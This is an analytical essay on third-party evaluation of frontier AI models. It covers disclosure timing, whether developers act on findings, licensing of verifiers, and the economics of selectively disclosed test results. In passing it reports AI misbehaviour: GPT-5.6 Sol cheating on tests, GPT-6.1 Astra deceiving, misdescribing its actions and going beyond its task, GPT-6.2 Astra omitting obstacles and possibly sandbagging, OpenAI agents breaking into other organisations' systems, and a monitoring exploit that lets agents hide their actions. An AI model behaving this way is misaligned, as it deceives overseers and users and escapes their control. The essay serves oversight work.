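A September 22 document by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with external safety experts, sets out what the company wants from outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas of work and seven principles.

Much of the document concerns safety cases, structured arguments that the company is managing the risks of some activity well enough. OpenAI wants assessors to check whether the evidence supports each claim, whether staff kept to the conditions in the argument, and whether the company's training methods reward deception. Other assessors would try to break the safeguards against misuse.

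Under the principles, a developer would get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it, and could request redactions. Software security has a similar custom: a researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw and waits, often for 90 days, before telling everyone else. The delay is well justified when a finding would help an attacker. If METR and Redwood had published the monitoring exploit in August, anyone with access to OpenAI's agents would have known how to hide their actions before OpenAI had closed the gap.

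But people make decisions while they wait. The pilot ended on August 11, and the evaluators published their summary 72 days later, on October 22. In between, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The delay may have had causes other than the repairs, but either way, customers deciding whether to trust OpenAI's agents did not know that two outsiders had found a possible way around the limits on Codex.

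Many findings would not help an attacker, such as METR's discovery that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tests, or a score that an evaluator could not reproduce. Delaying disclosure of such findings mainly protects the company's reputation. It may also do harm, because the developer can use the time to train the model to pass that particular test.

A sensible disclosure rule would depend on the finding. If assessors found an exploitable flaw, they could announce it and its severity at once but withhold the technical details until a fixed date. They would publish everything else when they finished. At the end of the waiting period, they would test the repair themselves, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published.

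### Whether companies act on the findings

The broadest evidence about what happens after third-party evaluators publish their findings comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published on November 18, 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about leading models. The researchers narrowed these down and searched public documents for a response to each remaining finding.

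| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and credited the finding for it. Only 25 findings received such a response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some form, and one case led to binding action.

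The 86% is probably higher than the share of findings that companies ignored. The study would count a developer as not responding if it fixed a flaw quietly or had already found the flaw in its own tests. Some findings may also have concerned models that the developer was about to replace. The problems behind the 14% of findings with a documented response were not necessarily fixed, because the study relied on what companies announced, and an announced fix may not work.

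Outsiders cannot tell whether a company acts on criticism or ignores it. The study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the fixes. A developer could do much of this without a new law by publishing a list of outside findings with its response to each.

### A supplement or a licence

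Developers generally treat outside assessment as a supplement to their own tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, argues in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can confirm a developer's claims, use methods the developer did not choose, and supply expertise it lacks. The report recommends outside assessment "where appropriate".

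The companies' own policies contain similar qualifications, which let the developer decide whether to use external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote the frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for such evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI's, which provides for them when they are "available and feasible". Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that the frameworks of five leading companies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

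Kalkar and colleagues support having independent verification organisations, rather than developers, judge whether an AI system meets set requirements. A public authority would license these expert bodies. Lawmakers would decide which uses need a check, so a model might need one for screening job applicants but not for drafting emails. Each finding would apply only to a stated version and use. Payment would go through a separate fund so that the developer did not pay its examiner directly.

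Licensing verifiers would not by itself improve the tests. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. A state that licenses verifiers now may give official approval to weak methods. If developers can choose their verifier, verifiers also have a reason to be lenient. A common fund would reduce that incentive only if it also assigned the work. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as Humane Intelligence, and might gain from a licensing system.

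The two positions disagree more about who can require tests than about the tests themselves. Supporters of licensing accept that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough, and the Forum accepts that outsiders can add something the developer cannot. But under the Forum's approach, nobody can require an outside check if a company does not want one. SB 813 also leaves the choice to the developer. Illinois will make outside checks mandatory in 2028, at least for the yearly audit, and that may give California's approved verifiers their first customers.

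## How much should unverified results count in a release decision?

The weight given to an unverified result should depend on what it would still show if the developer had picked it from all the test runs it could plausibly have made. An unfavourable result usually keeps its full weight, because a developer has little reason to search for one, but a favourable result can lose nearly all of its weight. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s as voluntary disclosure, in which an informed seller chooses what evidence to show a buyer.

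### Why silence can give a bad result away

In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that a seller who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it will end up revealing everything, even if no law requires disclosure.

Suppose each developer has one test score, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the reviewer knows that the score exists. If every developer withheld its score, the reviewer would assume the average, 50, so any developer with a higher score would gain by disclosing it. The remaining silent developers would then have scores of 50 or less, so the reviewer would assume 25, and developers with scores above 25 would disclose theirs too. The assumption would next fall to 12.5, and so on until only a developer with a score of zero had nothing to gain by disclosing. The reviewer can therefore treat silence as the worst possible score.

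The same reasoning applies to several results. A reviewer who knows that a developer ran ten tests but sees the results of only seven can assume that the other three went as badly as possible, because the developer would have a reason to show them if they had gone better.

The argument holds only if disclosure places little burden on the developer, the reviewer can confirm the evidence is genuine, and the reviewer assumes the worst. It also requires the reviewer to know what evidence exists, which reviewers of AI systems rarely do.

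### When the reviewer does not know what exists

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can hide bad news when others are unsure whether they have any evidence to disclose. In the example above, suppose there is only a 50% chance that the developer ran the test. A silent developer may then have a bad score or no score. In equilibrium, developers with scores below about 41 stay silent and those with higher scores disclose them. The silent group then consists of developers that didn't run the test, whose systems would average 50, and developers that did, whose scores average about 21. Together they average 41, so a developer with a score of 41 gains nothing by disclosing it.

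If q is the probability that the developer has a score, the cut-off is

100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

Even a small doubt about whether a test took place lets developers hide many bad results. If the reviewer is 90% sure that a score exists, developers can hide scores below 24, and at 99% they can still hide scores below 9. The same problem applies to the number of runs, because a reviewer can't tell seven withheld runs from seven that never took place.

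Being able to withhold results can also affect how a developer designs a test. *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure* (Shishkin, 2023) models a sender who designs a quality test that produces evidence only some of the time, and who can pretend that it produced none. When the test is unreliable in this sense, the sender chooses a pass/fail test, which reveals only whether quality is above or below a threshold. A reviewer who is told only that a system passed should therefore ask for the underlying score and find out who set the threshold.

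*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment testing a related model, in which an informed sender picks verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. This is some evidence that the theory describes how people behave, although an experimental game is much simpler than releasing an AI system.

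### One clean batch, or one of ten

Suppose a system works around its restrictions in either 0.1% or 1% of trials, and a reviewer initially considers the two rates equally likely. The developer presents a batch of 300 trials in which this never happened.

If the developer ran only this batch, its clean result is strong evidence that the system is the safer one. The safer system has a 74% chance of producing a clean batch and the other system has the 5% chance calculated earlier, a ratio of 15.1 to 1 before rounding. The reviewer started with even odds, so the probability that the system is the safer one rises to 15.1/16.1, or 94%.

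If the developer ran ten batches and presented this one because it was clean, the reviewer has to compare different probabilities. The safer system would almost certainly produce at least one clean batch in ten, and the other would do so 40% of the time. The ratio is now only 2.5 to 1, which gives a probability of 72%. For N batches, the ratio is

[1 − (1 − 0.741)ᴺ] / [1 − (1 − 0.049)ᴺ]

| Batches the developer ran | Probability of the safer system after one clean batch |
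|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 20 | 61% |
| 50 | 52% |
| 100 | 50% |

If a developer runs a hundred batches and shows a reviewer only a clean one, the reviewer is left with the even odds they started with, because either system would almost certainly produce at least one clean batch. The withheld batches would have shown which system it was, since even over ten batches the safer system would fail only about three times, compared with about 30 for the other.

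The 72% applies when the reviewer learns only that at least one of the ten batches was clean. A reviewer who knows that ten were run can ask to see the rest. The safer system would produce about seven clean batches out of ten on average, and the other would usually produce one or none. If the developer can show only one, the reviewer should be almost certain that it is the less safe system. Grossman and Milgrom's argument therefore works again when the reviewer knows the number of batches.

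The reviewer often has to guess how many batches the developer ran. If one batch and ten batches seemed equally likely before the developer reported a clean one, the probability that the system is the safer one is 80%. This is below 83%, the midpoint between 94% for one batch and 72% for ten, because a developer that ran ten batches was more likely to have a clean one to show.

### What each mistake would cost

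Whether 80% is enough depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let R be the harm from releasing the worse system and D the loss from holding back the safer one. Releasing is the better choice if the probability that the system is the safer one exceeds

R / (R + D)

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) calls this cut-off a safety standard. If a wrongful release and a wrongful delay are equally harmful, the standard is 50%, and the reviewer would release the system even if the developer picked the clean batch from ten. If a wrongful release is nine times as harmful, the standard is 90%, and the clean batch justifies release only if the developer ran no more than two batches. If a wrongful release is 99 times as harmful, a clean batch is not enough even if it was the only one the developer ran.

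R depends on how many people use the system and whether they can undo the damage. At a million tasks a week, a failure rate of 0.1% means 1,000 failures and a rate of 1% means 10,000. Customers may tolerate the extra 9,000 if each is an unwanted edit to a file with a backup, but they are much less likely to tolerate them if each is a leaked medical record.

Wrongful delay also does harm, although the harm is harder to see. Customers keep using an older model that may fail more often, and programmers miss flaws that the new model would have found. But the reviewer seldom has to choose between releasing a system now and never releasing it. If a further test takes two days, D is the harm from waiting two days, so the test is worthwhile in many cases where a year's delay would not be.

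### Weighing the results in practice

A reviewer can start by counting unfavourable results in full. In the example, a batch with two failures lowers the probability that the system is the safer one from 50% to 13%. If the developer chose that batch as the best of ten, the full evidence is even less favourable, so the reviewer has no reason to discount the result. Even when counted in full, however, a failure is not necessarily decisive. A batch with one failure in 300 raises the probability from 50% to 60%, because that result is closer to what the safer system would produce.

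The rule has exceptions for faulty test software and abandoned versions. The reviewer still has to determine which result would have helped the developer before calling a result unfavourable.

For favourable results, the reviewer has to consider how many attempts the developer did not report. The exact number is hard to guess, but it is often enough to find the number at which the decision would change, which is three batches with a standard of 90%. The reviewer can then judge whether three batches are plausible, as they are for an automated test that takes an afternoon. For a trial with hundreds of human participants, a second attempt would be expensive and hard to conceal, so the reviewer should discount the result only slightly. For ordinary scores, the reviewer can subtract the best-of-N inflation calculated earlier, unless the developer kept adjusting the system to the test between attempts.

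The reviewer can next make the decision using only verified results and see whether it changes. Suppose an outsider has run 300 trials on the version to be released and found no failures, which gives a figure of 94%. Adding a second batch with no failures, which the developer picked from ten, raises the figure to 97%. If the standard is 90%, the reviewer would release the system either way and need not find out how the developer chose its batch. If the standard is 95%, the release would depend on the unverified batch, so the reviewer would need to investigate it.

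Internal and outside test results can differ, as they did for GPT-6 Astra. Astra had the 0% rate of exceeding its limits described earlier, and it drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated, unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The tests used different scenarios, so all three findings can be correct. A buyer planning to give the model wide network access would still have made a more cautious decision based on the outside result than on OpenAI's.

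If the decision depends on an unverified result, the reviewer can ask for the one missing check that could change it. In the example with ten hidden batches, the reviewer is 72% confident that the system is the safer one and needs to be 90% confident. Another 300 trials would be a poor check, because even the safer system fails at least once in 26% of batches that size. It would be better to have an outsider run 1,000 trials and pass the system if it fails at most three times. The safer system would pass 98% of the time and the other 1% of the time. A pass would raise the reviewer's confidence above 99%, and a fail would lower it to about 5%. Rerunning a coding benchmark might take just as much work without changing the decision.

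Buyers can do such a check only if their contract allows it. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that nearly signed an AI platform licence that prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. US federal agencies are in a stronger position because guidance from the Office of Management and Budget requires them to keep the ability to test and monitor the AI they buy. Before deploying a system for a use that the guidance classes as high-impact, agencies must also test it in conditions that reflect real use.

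### Learning from a limited release

A limited release can provide evidence that no pre-release test would, because customers bring their own tasks. Suppose 50 organisations each let the system do 200 tasks under monitoring, for a total of 10,000. The safer system would fail about ten times and the less safe one about 100 times. If the monitor caught only half of the failures, the counts would be about five and 50, still easy to tell apart. The less safe system would do far less damage in this trial than in a week with a million tasks.

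OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations, but planned to extend it to all paying ChatGPT customers over the following days. It also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to every external use in which the model operates tools, which takes significant computing power. The monitoring could produce a lot of useful evidence, but the results remain unverified until an outsider sees the logs, and a few days is little time to study them before the number of users grows.

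A trial period produces evidence only if someone has decided what to measure. Ho and colleagues mention a leading law firm whose lawyers tried an AI assistant for more than a year, apparently without rigorously measuring whether it made them more productive. Before the first customer gets access, the developer or buyer should therefore decide how many failures would stop the expansion.

Limited release is a bad way to test for irreversible harm. One serious misuse of a biological capability would be too many, and a few weeks without an incident would provide little evidence about such a rare risk.

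### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model had fallen short of its safety and alignment standards in internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and in some tests described its actions inaccurately. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

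Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another way, becoming less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before it had finished a task. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. A developer that reported only task completion rates could have presented GPT-6.1 Astra as progress.

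Press reports of the decision mentioned no scores or outside confirmation of the findings, but a reviewer could reasonably accept them. OpenAI had little reason to invent the failures, since it gave up a flagship product the day before its developer conference. It did have some reason to look cautious, because its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But even a reviewer who heavily discounted the findings for that reason would have had no good evidence for releasing the model.

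OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, nearly two months after it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). If scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra was a mistake, users went without a better model for less than two months, and OpenAI lost the revenue from it.

It is less clear how serious a reporting problem must be for OpenAI to withhold a model. One of its reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was the way the model reported its work to users. The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates the new model similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when it reports its work. These omissions may have been less serious than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted them in exchange for other improvements. Readers would need scores for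 GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to know.

The biology test results for GPT-6.2 Astra also conflict. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed little improvement over GPT-6 Astra, while the outside evaluator Sequitur Research found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed, which is possible but unproven. A reviewer who counts unfavourable results in full would plan for the larger improvement. OpenAI already applies the safeguards for its "High" level in biology, so the disagreement affects the decision only if the model might have reached "Critical". The most useful missing check is therefore an outside test of whether the model has reached that level.

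The GPT-6.1 Astra case shows that unfavourable internal results can stop a release at OpenAI, but not how often they do, because a company could release a model despite similar results and keep those results private.

### Does discounting punish honest developers?

An honest developer that ran only one batch of tests and reports it should get the full 94%. If the reviewer thinks one batch and ten batches are equally likely, the developer gets only 80%. If release requires 90%, the developer faces a delay because of what other companies might have done.

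Taking every clean batch at face value would also hurt honest developers. A developer that runs one batch would get the worse system past review 5% of the time, while one that runs ten and reports only the best would succeed 40% of the time and could then sell its system alongside the honest developer's. Discounting unverified results removes most of that advantage.

The honest developer can also avoid the discount by proving how many batches it ran, for example with the run register described earlier. A developer that registered a single batch before starting it should get the full 94%. A developer without a register can let an outsider run a new batch. Reviewers should keep the discount proportionate. When Epoch reran a popular science test, it found that developers' scores were on average only about a point too high, so a score that any customer can check deserves much less suspicion than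 a private safety test result.

Reviewers should state the number of attempts they assumed and the standard they applied, so that the developer can dispute them. Cotra similarly argues that if outside evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions, readers can form their own views and find out which evaluators are competent.

### Can a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A company that must publish every result may prefer not to look for bad ones. Herresthal cites formal work that supports this objection. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), Farrell (1985) and Shavell (1994) found that companies can have a stronger incentive to pay for information when disclosure is voluntary. A company that stays silent then looks as if it is hiding something, so it tests in order to have something to show. If disclosure were mandatory, it could skip testing and truthfully report that it has no results.

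In Herresthal's own model, the problem can arise even if tests cost nothing. A company tests a product until a deadline, and a reviewer then decides whether to keep it on the market. Both want to keep safe products and withdraw unsafe ones, but the company has a lower safety standard. Herresthal compares observable testing, where the reviewer sees everything, with hidden testing, where the company can choose whether to disclose its findings. At any moment a test may prove the product safe or unsafe. Proof tends to come sooner for safe products, so confidence that the product is safe falls as time passes without a result.

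Suppose 800 of 1,000 products are safe and the reviewer has a standard of 70%. Over the whole testing period, tests would prove 86% of the safe products safe and 63% of the unsafe ones unsafe. With these invented numbers, Herresthal's model gives the following outcomes, using the equilibrium that is best for the company under hidden testing.

| Company's standard | Testing | Safe products kept (of 800) | Unsafe products kept (of 200) |
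|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Observable | 800 | 117 |
| 30% | Hidden | 800 | 74 |
| 55% | Observable | 692 | 0 |
| 55% | Hidden | 800 | 74 |

With a standard of 30%, the company stops observable tests a little over halfway through, when the reviewer's confidence in a product without a result has dropped to 70%. The company would want to know if further testing showed that the product was unsafe. But if there were still no result, the reviewer would withdraw a product that the company wants to sell. If it tests in private, the company can continue until the deadline without that risk. It reports the products that prove unsafe because, like the reviewer, it doesn't want them sold, so more unsafe products leave the market than with observable tests.

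With a standard of 55%, the company is cautious enough to test until the deadline under both rules, so secrecy only stops the reviewer from withdrawing products that have no clear result. The reviewer keeps 108 more safe products but also 74 more unsafe ones. This leaves the reviewer worse off, because by its own standard each unsafe product is as bad as losing 2.3 safe ones.

So hidden testing helps the reviewer in this model if the company is much less cautious than the reviewer and the reviewer already leans towards keeping the product. The company must also care somewhat about safety. If it wanted to sell the product whatever the tests found, it would gain nothing from testing in private, and the reviewer would do equally well under both rules.

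The objection is weaker for some safety tests than for others. In many AI safety tests, the absence of failures is good news. Herresthal notes that if confidence rises while no result arrives, the company never has a strategic reason to stop testing, and secrecy cannot benefit the reviewer. That would be true of a test in which any failure proves the system unsafe. But failures are usually weaker evidence than that, and in a variant of the model where evidence accumulates gradually in both directions, secrecy can help both the company and the reviewer. The objection therefore cannot be dismissed for AI.

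A duty to disclose results discourages only tests that the developer is free to skip, so a reviewer can reduce the problem by requiring the tests. For example, it could demand 1,000 trials before release and treat a missing batch as unfavourable. Such demands need enforcement, and the reviewer has more leverage while the developer still needs its approval. Herresthal points out that drug companies often fail to carry out studies that regulators request after approving a drug, when the main sanction left is to withdraw it.

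The reviewer could also inspect the company's full test record at random, with a fixed probability. In Herresthal's model, when hidden testing would benefit both sides, random inspection is even better for the reviewer. In the example with the 30% standard, the best probability is 24%. The company still tests until the deadline, because the record will probably stay private. The number of unsafe products kept falls from 74 to 56, but 26 fewer safe products are kept. If inspection were more likely, the company would stop early again. The right probability depends on the company's own safety standard, which a reviewer of AI systems would have to estimate, so requiring the tests is simpler if the reviewer has the power to do so.
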